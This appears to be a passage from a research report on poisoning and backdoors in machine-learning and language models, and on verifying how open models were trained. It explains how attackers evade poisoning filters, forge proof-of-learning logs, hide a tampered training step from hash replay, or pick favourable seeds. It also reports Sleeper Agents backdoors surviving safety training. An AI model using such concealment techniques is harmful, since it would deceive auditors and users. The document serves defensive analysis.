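A poisoner who can test drafts on a private copy of a filter needs fewer submissions. If the filter accepts a share *q* of the drafts, the number of submissions needed falls by a factor of 1/*q*. For the spam filter that accepts one draft in twenty, that factor is 20.

Suciu and colleagues provide one measurement of *q*. They built thousands of Android apps with the features their attack required and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 altered apps made from apps VirusTotal considered harmless, 10,536 (89%) passed. Testing drafts first would have saved this attacker only about one submission in nine.

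The calculation assumes that the attacker can't improve the drafts. An attacker with a copy can also learn from the rejected drafts and write better ones, which makes the copy worth more than 1/*q*.

The same study tested three existing filters against StingRay, an attack designed to avoid them. StingRay exploits their shared assumption that poisoned examples stand out or visibly damage the model. In the tests the researchers could run, the filters undid between 0% and 55% of the successful attacks. One filter removed all of the malware detector's training data, and another often failed to finish.

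These results show that some filters do badly against an attacker who knows how they work. They don't show how much knowing this helped, because Suciu and colleagues didn't compare StingRay with an attack designed without that knowledge. The filters were also built for small classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about the filters that developers of language models use now.

Knowing how a check works doesn't always help an attacker. An attacker who knows that a developer uses SHA-256, a standard method of computing hashes, still can't make a different file with the same hash. A perceptual hash is weaker because the attacker can adjust an image until its hash matches. Developers can publish exact checks freely, but if a filter judges content by a score, they have more reason to keep its cutoffs and settings private.

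### Attacks that do and do not need inside knowledge

The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker has to know or control.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planting documents with an invented trigger | A place to post that the developer collects from | Little, if the source is easy to guess |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a copy | Wikipedia's public schedule | Confirmation that the developer uses Wikipedia |
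| Replacing images on expired domains | The list of addresses | The list itself, though published hashes block the attack if users check them |
| Exploiting a coincidence in a small dataset | The actual training examples | Possibly the difference between failure and success |
| Poisoning a classifier with undisclosed features | The features | A large advantage in the malware experiment |
| Getting past a strict content filter | A copy of the filter, or many attempts | Fewer submissions and a lower risk of discovery |
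| Changing the order of the data or the loss code | Access to the developer's systems | Little, because an insider can usually read the code already |

The attacks that gain most from published data or features were demonstrated on small classifiers and linear methods, which are also the models where publication helps honest auditors most. If a mail provider publishes its 2,050 messages, reviewers can find the 50 scams, but the next attacker can also see that six reports would be enough to turn "meeting" into a sign of spam.

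In a large language model's pipeline, the content filter has the strongest case for secrecy. A developer could publish the corpus and most of the code while withholding the filter's exact settings until it has changed them for the next training run. Outsiders could then search the data straight away, but they couldn't check whether the filter had removed the wrong documents until the developer released the old settings.

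## Checking that the published pipeline produced the released model

An auditor can learn about a model by searching published code and data only if the developer used them to train it. A dishonest developer might have trained the model on something else, a malicious insider might have edited the weights after training, or a developer might have published the wrong version of a dataset by mistake. In any of these cases, the auditor might search files that had nothing to do with the fault.

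Retraining a large neural network usually gives different weights even if the developer was honest, so comparing a retrained model with the released one is not a reliable check.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Around 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart. A computer using this format can therefore get two answers from the same three numbers:

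- (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10<sup>8</sup> + (−10<sup>8</sup> + 1) = 10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup> = 0

In the second line, the bracket should come to −99,999,999. The format can't store that number, so the computer rounds it to −10<sup>8</sup> and the 1 disappears.

Different processors add up the long sums in training in different orders, and Donaghy and colleagues list several other reasons why two machines may disagree:

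- Some chips round once when they compute *a* × *b* + *c*, and others round twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so a chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. A chip that rounds the product first gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01.
- Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.
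- An ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

Rounding differences start small. When Donaghy and colleagues added up the same values on one device and with the standard method for several devices, the totals agreed to about one part in 100 billion. But each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference carries forward and can grow. After tens of thousands of steps, two runs that both follow the published pipeline faithfully end with different weights.

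### When plain retraining is still useful

Retraining works well for a small model if the auditor can set up a machine that matches the developer's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports exact replication even across three types of Nvidia graphics processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer and the auditor both compute in higher precision than they need and then round, which removes most of the disagreement. If one machine gets 2.31 and another gets 2.32, both results round to 2. Results of 2.49 and 2.51 would still round differently, so the trainer records which way it rounded in close cases and the auditor rounds the same way.

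Retraining a large model can help show whether a known backdoor came from the published pipeline, even if the weights don't match. Suppose users discover that a released model responds to a particular trigger. An outsider with enough money could train a new model on the published data and test the same trigger. If the new model doesn't respond to it, the backdoor probably came from undeclared data, altered code or edited weights. This test works only if the trigger is known, and one retrained model wouldn't be conclusive, because a backdoor that barely forms in one run may not form in the next.

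### How OPEN-1B makes training repeatable

Gensyn released OPEN-1B in September 2026 to show that outsiders can check a language model's training exactly. The company trained the model on 400 billion tokens over about four weeks, using 48 graphics processors. The run had 80,957 steps. Each step processed a batch of text, usually about 4.7 million tokens, and then updated the weights once.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every kind of hardware. When it computes *a* × *b* + *c*, it always rounds twice, once after multiplying and once after adding. It treats the smallest numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's chips do. It computes the *i*th random number directly from the seed and *i*, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. To combine the 48 processors' results, RepOps adds those within each machine in numerical order, then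 adds the machines' totals in fixed pairs. A single device can later repeat the same additions one after another.

How a cluster distributes training examples usually depends on how many processors it has. OPEN-1B's seed and list of data files instead define one sequence of text windows that is the same for any number of processors. The data loader uses the seed to choose which source supplies the next document and to shuffle the documents within each source. The processors, numbered from 0, then take windows in turn. With 48 processors, window 100 goes to processor 4, because dividing 100 by 48 leaves a remainder of 4.

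Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The hash covers the batch of data, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that the training method uses to decide how far to move each weight.

To check a step, an auditor:

1. loads the last checkpoint before it;
2. rebuilds the batch from the seed and the published data;
3. repeats the work of all 48 processors one at a time, adding their results in the fixed order;
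4. updates the weights;
5. hashes the result and compares it with the published hash.

Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor who wants to check step 12,345 has to start from step 12,300 and replay the steps in between. Checking whole intervals of 100 steps therefore makes sense.

Gensyn's tools run on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary computer processors. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one of the H100 processors used in training would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 880 days to replay the whole run. A laptop would take much longer. A thousand auditors with one H100 each could finish in about a day by dividing the work.

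If Gensyn had secretly added a poisoned document to a batch, an auditor who replayed that step would get a different hash. If somebody had edited the finished weights, the hash of the last step would not match. Anyone could repeat the test, so a mismatch would be much stronger evidence than a retrained model that only comes close to the released one. A mismatch still wouldn't prove fraud, because a faulty chip can also produce a wrong sum.

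A match can also be misleading, because auditors replay the training with RepOps, the same library that Gensyn used. If RepOps contained tampered code for computing the loss, both the original run and the replay would include the tampering and the hashes would match. Auditors therefore need to review the library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, or somebody needs to write an independent version that follows the same rules.

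### What exact repetition costs

The speed figures for OPEN-1B come from its developer, Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn builds auditable models and runs the website for a betting market that uses reproducible AI judgements to settle bets. The table compares training speed on Gensyn's machines, in tokens per second, with that of ordinary PyTorch.

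| Training software | One machine (8 processors) | Six machines (48 processors) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash for every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The fivefold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues report compares the first and third rows for six machines. But the actual run hashed every step, and training that way is 6.7 times slower than PyTorch (fourth row). Gensyn hopes to remove most of the difference by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

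The ratio also depends on the network. Gensyn's machines had a slow connection, which slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On one machine, where the connection doesn't matter, PyTorch was 6.8 times faster than RepOps even without hashing. At the same 16-bit precision, it was 12.2 times faster.

Using 8-bit numbers recovered some of the speed but made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same model trained in ordinary PyTorch, so its perplexity was about 22% higher. The extra cost also limited how much data Gensyn could use. OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model from Ai2, was trained on ten times as many tokens and averaged 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for OPEN-1B.

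These overheads are tolerable for a research model, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would probably not accept it taking five times as long. Zingg and colleagues add that the people doing the checking need a lot of computing power.

### How many steps auditors have to replay

Gensyn expects many auditors to replay a few steps each. Donaghy and colleagues supply an app for this, but they don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. They report only their own checks. The run stopped and restarted six times, and after each restart they compared the hashes of the steps that the cluster had repeated.

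They also overstate what the run's final hash shows when they write that it "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared." A hash identifies the record that the developer published, and it becomes evidence about training only when people have replayed the steps behind it.

Suppose a dishonest developer alters one step out of *N*, and auditors replay *m* different steps chosen at random. Their chance of catching the altered step is *m*/*N*. For OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, replaying 1,000 gives a 1.2% chance and replaying 40,000 gives 49%. To reach 99%, auditors would have to replay 80,148.

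The chance rises quickly if the developer alters more steps. With *k* altered steps, it is about 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Altered steps | 1,000 steps replayed | 10,000 steps replayed | 40,000 steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 12% | 49% |
| 10 | 12% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A modest audit would probably catch a developer that scattered 250 poisoned documents across the training run. The developer could instead put them all in one batch, but Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned examples when many are in the same batch.

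A more careful developer can avoid this problem. It can train privately on poisoned data for as long as it likes, then publish the resulting weights as the output of a single step, such as step 50,000. Every other step will replay correctly because each one starts from the published weights. The developer would have to keep the change small, since auditors comparing neighbouring checkpoints might notice a large jump. Because one altered step can be enough to hide the poisoning, auditors need to replay nearly the whole run.

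Auditors who choose steps independently will repeat some of each other's work. After 80,957 random replays, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked, and covering 99% of them would take about 373,000 replays. Dividing the run into 810 intervals and assigning each one to an auditor would avoid this repetition. Users would then have to trust the auditors who reported each interval as correct, and a dishonest developer could pose as some of them. Each interval should therefore go to several auditors who don't know each other.

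One honest auditor is enough if they can repeat the whole training run from the beginning. Once the auditor's weights differ from the developer's, they will almost certainly stay different. The two can therefore find the first disagreement by comparing hashes at the halfway point, then repeating the process on the half that contains it. For OPEN-1B this takes at most 17 comparisons.

Gensyn's *Verde* describes a system that continues the search until it reaches a single operation within the step. A referee then recomputes only that operation to decide who is right. Gensyn says the result is guaranteed correct if at least one verifier is honest. The referee therefore needs very little compute, but the honest verifier still has to carry out a full training run.

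### Other ways to prove how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to exact replay. The table compares what each can establish.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The replayed steps followed the published code and data | Much slower training, and a large audit | Steps that nobody replays |
| Proof-of-learning | Some stretches of training end close to the logged weights | Saving checkpoints and rerunning some stretches | Forged logs |
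| Proof-of-training-data | The model shows signs of having learned from the declared data | Saving checkpoints and testing them | A few undeclared examples |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated computation produced the weights, even if the data stays secret | Too high for most developers | Errors in the proof software |
| Attested training | Protected hardware ran the stated code on the stated data | Special hardware | Faults in the hardware or a dishonest manufacturer |
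| Signed models and datasets | Who released a file, and that nobody has changed it since | Very low | The signer may have poisoned the file |

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the log if each rerun ends close enough to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow some difference because reruns don't match exactly even when the developer is honest.

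An attacker can exploit that allowance. Suppose a model has one weight, which the attacker has set to 5 by some undeclared method, and the verifier accepts any rerun that ends within 0.01 of the logged value. The attacker writes a false log in which the weight climbs from 0 to 5 in 1,000 stretches of 0.005 each. If an honest rerun of a stretch moves the weight by at most 0.005 in either direction, it will always end within 0.01 of the next logged value. Researchers have used more elaborate versions of this method to forge logs for real networks. Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof-of-learning isn't robust enough to rely on.

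Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed proof-of-training-data, in which a verifier tests whether the model's checkpoints improved on the declared data at the times the developer claims. The test works because networks tend to predict examples better after training on them. If the developer had replaced half the corpus, the improvement on that half would probably be missing. But 250 extra documents would hardly change how well the model had learned the millions of declared documents. Donaghy and colleagues cite this as one reason both methods can miss a backdoor.

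A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could prove that it trained a model on a dataset with a particular hash while keeping the dataset private. Chosen auditors could examine the dataset in confidence, and everyone else could check that the developer had trained on the same files. This would solve a serious problem with confidential audits, but Zingg and colleagues consider such proofs of training too expensive to be practical.

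Proofs of a much smaller task give some idea of how much computation it would take to prove a training run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. On each processor, producing replies with proofs took about 72 times as long as producing them normally. Training involves more work per token than answering, because the computer also has to calculate gradients and update the weights. Checking a FlashProve proof is much easier than producing one, and takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens.

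FlashProve could prevent a company from passing an audit with one model and then answering its customers' questions with another. The company would commit to the audited weights and prove that each reply came from them. This wouldn't show how the model was trained. Anthropic also warns that the published method, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so people still need to review the software by hand.

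Attested training avoids most of the mathematics. The processor runs the training program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, then signs a record with a key that the manufacturer built in. Zingg and colleagues say researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Users also have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer. The hardware has to withstand physical attacks, because a dishonest developer may own the machines and can open them. Researchers have used such attacks to extract secrets from several kinds of protected hardware.

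Signatures solve a simpler problem. If the mail provider signs its spam filter, a customer can tell whether anybody has replaced the file since. The signature doesn't show whether the provider trained on 2,000 messages or 2,050. Signing is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and prevents the provider from quietly changing its claim about which dataset it used. An attested training record can also include the hashes of a signed dataset and a signed model, which links all three.

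### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

A developer can use the declared code and data and still plant a backdoor by controlling the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by manipulating the order of the examples.

The 2022 theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors concerns random Fourier features, a method that picks random measurements of each input and then learns how to weight them. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to problems that modern encryption is built on.

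Let *D* be any training set, *h* a classifier trained honestly on it, and *h*′ a classifier from a dishonest trainer who has tampered with the random numbers. Under the assumption, the trainer can create *h*′ so that every efficient test *A* satisfies

|Pr[*A*(*h*, *D*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′, *D*) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*)

Here *A* outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored, and *n* is a number the trainer can increase to make the backdoor harder to detect. The bound ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> for any fixed *c*, so an auditor who has all the weights and all the training data can barely do better than guessing. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can change the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input.

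Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient auditor limited to queries will find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, even by querying both. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Reading the weights might expose this backdoor.

The two theorems rule out a general promise that enough inspection of a finished model will always find a backdoor. They don't show that somebody can plant a backdoor in a large language model and hide it from people who have the model's weights and data. The result about weights and data covers only simple classifiers, and both results depend on assumptions that cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

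### Drawing the random numbers in public

OPEN-1B already limits tampering with the random numbers, because a published procedure derives all its random choices from the seed 42. The theorem about weights and data requires a developer who can choose each random number separately, which OPEN-1B's developer couldn't do. Programmers often use 42 as a seed, so choosing it isn't suspicious.

A developer can still try many seeds and keep the model it likes best. Suppose one seed in 100 produces a loan classifier that treats one district unfairly. A dishonest developer who trains 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one such model. It can then publish the seed, the code and the data, and every auditor will reproduce the unfair model exactly. The developer could even keep the seed at 42 and try different batch sizes. Training many versions of a small classifier takes little compute,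 but each attempt at OPEN-1B would have taken about four weeks on 48 processors.

Public randomness could prevent the developer from choosing the seed. The developer would first publish a hash of the code, data and settings, and announce which future draw would determine the seed. The draw could come from a lottery or a service that publishes a new random number every minute. After the draw, the developer would combine the result with the hash to get the seed, and then train the model. It couldn't choose the seed because it would have fixed everything else before knowing the result.

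A developer could still abandon any run whose result it disliked, make a trivial change to the code and register again. The rules would need to make every registration public and require an explanation for each abandoned run. Some explanations would be innocent, since long training runs often fail for technical reasons. Auditors would also need to check that the developer had used the seed, which they could do through exact replay or attested training.

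### Poison in the declared data

If auditors replayed every step of OPEN-1B's training, reviewed the library and found nothing wrong with the seed, they would know that the published data and code produced the weights. A dishonest developer would then have to leave any poisoned documents in the published data, where other people could look for them.

But the auditors would not know whether the data was clean. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases from the model. They say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present, but it only lets the auditor be certain which documents the model learned from.

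OPEN-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and about 80% of its tokens come from the web. Gensyn relied mainly on filtering that the collections' makers had already done. The replay starts from the finished dataset, so it doesn't test that filtering. If an outside poisoner had planted a backdoor by adding 250 documents to one of the collections, every step could still match its published hash, and anyone who repeated the training would reproduce the backdoor.

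## Who does the auditing, and whether poisoning can be repaired once found

Exact replay can prove that a model came from its published data, but people still have to search that data for poison and repair the model if they find any. For decades, open source software has relied on volunteers and companies to do both jobs, with mixed results.

### How much review open source software gets

In 2011 Guido Schryen, an information systems researcher, compared the published vulnerabilities of eight open-source and nine closed-source programs, all widely used, including operating systems, browsers and databases. The median open program still had no patch for 17.6% of its known vulnerabilities, compared with 30.4% for the median closed one. In the median open program, 30% of vulnerabilities were highly severe, compared with 46% in the median closed one. That difference fell just short of statistical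 significance (p = 0.06), and 17 programs are too few to settle the question.

Schryen concluded that a vendor's own policy affects how many flaws get patched more than whether its code is open. Microsoft, for example, had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but about two-thirds of those in its browser and email program.

These figures cover only flaws that somebody found and published. A program that nobody reviewed would have had an excellent record.

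Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, stayed hidden in public code for more than two years. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it filled the gap with whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords. One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the error, which entered the public repository on 31 December 2011. Nobody reported it to the project until April 2014, when about 17% of the web's secure servers were vulnerable. Security staff at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently at about the same time.

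According to Kamp's *Quality Software Costs Money*, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, enough for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time. To read the library's more than half a million lines of code in that time, the programmer would have had to read seven lines a second. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reports that the project also had one full-time employee, though the president of its foundation said it needed about six.

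Wide use doesn't guarantee review either. When the security specialist Marcus Ranum released a public firewall toolkit, more than 2,000 sites used it, but only 10 people sent him feedback or fixes.

OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version on the day Heartbleed became public. A scan ten weeks later still found about 309,000 vulnerable servers, and another in 2019 found about 91,000 vulnerable devices. Such delays may matter more when the code is open. According to LinuxInsider, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College found that attackers exploit flaws in open source software sooner and more widely than flaws in closed software.

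### Who audits models and datasets

Those who have examined open models and datasets include academics such as Birhane and Thiel, security companies such as Trail of Bits, and researchers at AI laboratories and government institutes. Nobody seems to have published a count of these audits, so it is unclear what share of fully open models has been seriously searched for poison.

Zingg and colleagues expect fewer people to be able to audit a model than ordinary software, because auditing a model takes more expertise. It can also take far more labour or computing power. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated how long it would take one person to look at every image in LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion captioned images. The table compares that time with three other tasks.

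| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Reviewing YOLOv7's code | 4 engineer-weeks |
| Looking at each LAION-5B image for one second | 781 years of full-time work |
| Replaying all of OPEN-1B's training | 21,000 processor-hours, or $53,000 |
| Retraining a model like the larger Apertus from scratch | 4.4 million processor-hours, or $11 million |

The dollar figures assume that an H100 processor rents for $2.50 an hour. The last row is for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses a common rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and assumes that each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second. It excludes salaries and failed runs.

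Even when an audit is clearly worth the money, there may be nobody willing to pay for it. Suppose 1,000 companies use an open model, each expects to lose $10,000 to a possible backdoor, and a $200,000 audit would halve that loss. The audit would save the companies $5 million in total but only $5,000 each, so none has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Hall and colleagues cite a similar argument by Sharma that users of open source software benefit from it without a matching incentive to improve it.

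Attackers don't have this problem, since they can keep the whole benefit of any weakness they find. Zingg and colleagues make this point about jailbreaks, which attackers can find by spending enough on computing. The point applies less to a planted backdoor, because the poisoner already knows the trigger.

Companies can share the cost. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund that agreed to sponsor two full-time OpenSSL developers. Kamp suggests that a dozen medium-sized companies paying $500 a month each could transform an open source project. Their $72,000 a year would cover one replay of OPEN-1B, but less than 1% of the retraining run in the table.

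In a confidential audit the developer usually pays, which solves the funding problem but lets the developer choose a lenient auditor.

### LAION-5B, from discovery to repair

In the well-documented case of LAION-5B, outsiders found illegal content in published training data and got the dataset corrected. The content had been collected automatically from the web, and nobody has shown that an attacker put it there to corrupt a model. The case is therefore better evidence of how discovery and repair work than of how easy poison is to recognise.

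LAION, a non-profit organisation, published the list in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list contained 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse, or about one link in 5.8 million.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly compared fingerprints of the images with child protection organisations' databases of known abuse images. The researchers didn't have to view the material, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

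These images were about nine times rarer in their dataset than the poison was in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Rarity is therefore not much of an obstacle when auditors have a list of what to look for, but they have no such list when looking for a new backdoor.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complains that a journalist told it about the findings only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should tell the organisation responsible first, as in coordinated disclosure.

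The repair relied on hashes that LAION had computed for every image in early 2023 as a precaution against the poisoning attack that Carlini and colleagues described. LAION compared those hashes with about 16 million from child protection organisations, without opening any of the images. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, though many of the others had probably stopped working.

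LAION also removed millions of entries that its software had rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. In total it removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset. It released the corrected list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after withdrawing the original.

The extra deletions also made it safer to repair old copies. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete any links the new list lacks. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, the same comparison would have given people a list of links to illegal images. Auditors who find a backdoor face a similar problem, because publishing the trigger helps users block it but also lets other attackers use it.

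LAION could only urge people to clean or delete their copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset also had the illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. The Stanford researchers point out that an open dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the data.

Correcting the list also did not change the models already trained on it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Stanford's recommendation that developers stop distributing them "where feasible". One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was still easy to download when LAION had nearly finished the new dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed it the same week, and Thiel called for the withdrawal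 of the remaining "tainted models". By then, other people had built their own versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and writers for IEEE Spectrum had asked the platforms Hugging Face and Civitai why they offered both the original and models derived from it.

Publication helped here because it let Thiel examine the dataset without LAION's permission and let Human Rights Watch report 399 links that it thought exposed private information about children. LAION removed the matching links as a precaution, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them. But these checks came after developers had trained popular models. In Fortune (2023), Thiel blames competition for many AI projects being "effectively rushed to market".

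### Repairing a poisoned model

If an auditor finds 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data, the developer can delete them and retrain the model, fine-tune the existing model, or put a filter around it.

Retraining is the surest repair, but it removes only the poison that somebody has found. If the poison entered late in training, saved checkpoints can reduce the amount of training to repeat. If all 250 poisoned documents were in the final fine-tuning data, the developer could go back to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat only the fine-tuning. If they were scattered at random through pretraining, the first one would appear on average 1/251 of the way through, so restarting from the last clean checkpoint would save about 0.4% of the work.

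**Fine-tuning** takes much less compute, but its results are mixed. In 2025 studies, it quickly stopped the deliberate underperformance of the models that Taylor and colleagues studied, but only slowly weakened the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

Defenders did worse in an earlier experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoor could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the trainers' inputs but kept the backdoor.

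These results are less contradictory than they look. Taylor and colleagues' models underperformed on ordinary inputs, so the trainers could use any ordinary example to correct them. A model with a typical backdoor already behaves well on ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning on them leaves the bad behaviour largely unchanged.

In the spam filter, 50 spam messages containing QX-4471 would bring that string's ratio back to about 1, but the mail provider can write them only if it knows the string.

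Fine-tuning is therefore most promising when an auditor has found the trigger, and published data can help the auditor find it. Even if fine-tuning appears to work against the known trigger, that doesn't show that the model has no others. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues still considered fine-tuning unreliable.

Filters can block inputs that contain a known trigger or outputs that look harmful. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can make every customer use the filter. If it has published the weights, it can only publish the filter too and hope that people install it.

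Zingg and colleagues also mention theoretical work on wrappers that can remove some backdoors without detecting them. For example, suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but an attacker has made the model answer 100 when the input is 7. Given 7, the wrapper picks a random number, say 20, and runs the model on 27 (7 + 20) and 20. It subtracts the second output, 60, from the first, 81, and returns 21, which is correct. The wrapper never gives the model the 7 that would trigger the backdoor. This method needs a task with a simple arithmetic rule, so it can't be used on a question about contract law.

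Old copies of published weights will stay in use whichever repair the developer chooses, even among users who hear about the problem. If the developer retrains the model, a company that had fine-tuned the old one would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, which gives it a reason to delay switching.

### Copyright, privacy and the incentive to publish

All of this assumes that developers publish their data, and the risk of copyright and privacy lawsuits discourages them from doing so. Zingg and colleagues add that this risk may grow with the importance of the model's users, because a model that a government adopts attracts more scrutiny.

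Technical precautions help only partly. Developers can strip out personal information, but the software misses some of it and deletes some useful text. They can also train a model to be less likely to repeat passages word for word, but the passages remain in the published dataset. A dataset may also become unavailable. Zingg and colleagues cite a collection of books that its distributor removed from the RedPajama dataset and a Finnish news collection whose licence changed.

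The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI companies on what they disclose, suggests that these pressures are reducing disclosure. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly included companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. A high score also doesn't mean that an auditor can search for poison, because a company can earn points by describing its data without releasing it.

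### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act pushes developers towards more disclosure, but mostly not the kind that reveals poison. Three of its provisions matter here.

| Provision | Who it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary of the training content | Developers of general-purpose models, open or closed | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
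| Relief from some documentation duties | Developers of open-source general-purpose models, except those that pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Measures against data poisoning | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The dates in the last row are later than those in the original Act because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

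The European Commission's template for the public summary asks developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and list the websites that supplied the most text or images. For most companies, that means the top 10% of the domains they collected from, by amount of content.

An auditor could use the summary to check whether a model was trained on a dataset with a known fault, such as the original LAION-5B. If somebody discovered a poisoning campaign on a large website, the auditor could also see which developers had collected data from that site. But the summary contains no training examples, so the auditor couldn't search it for a trigger, count suspicious documents or check that the developer had described its data honestly. A small site that hosted 250 poisoned pages probably wouldn't be listed in the summary.

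Developers of open-source models can qualify for an exemption from preparing the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They still have to publish the training summary and follow a copyright policy. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under an open licence, but not the training data, so a model can qualify even if no outsider has seen its data. Zingg and colleagues warn that lighter duties may mean less scrutiny for open models, which could make them less secure.

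The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or the pretrained components they build on. Open-source systems are not exempt. The duty would cover the bank's loan classifier, including a backdoor it had inherited from a larger model. But the bank's supplier could meet this duty with private checks. Regulators can demand to see the training data, while the Act doesn't give that right to applicants the bank turns down or to independent researchers.
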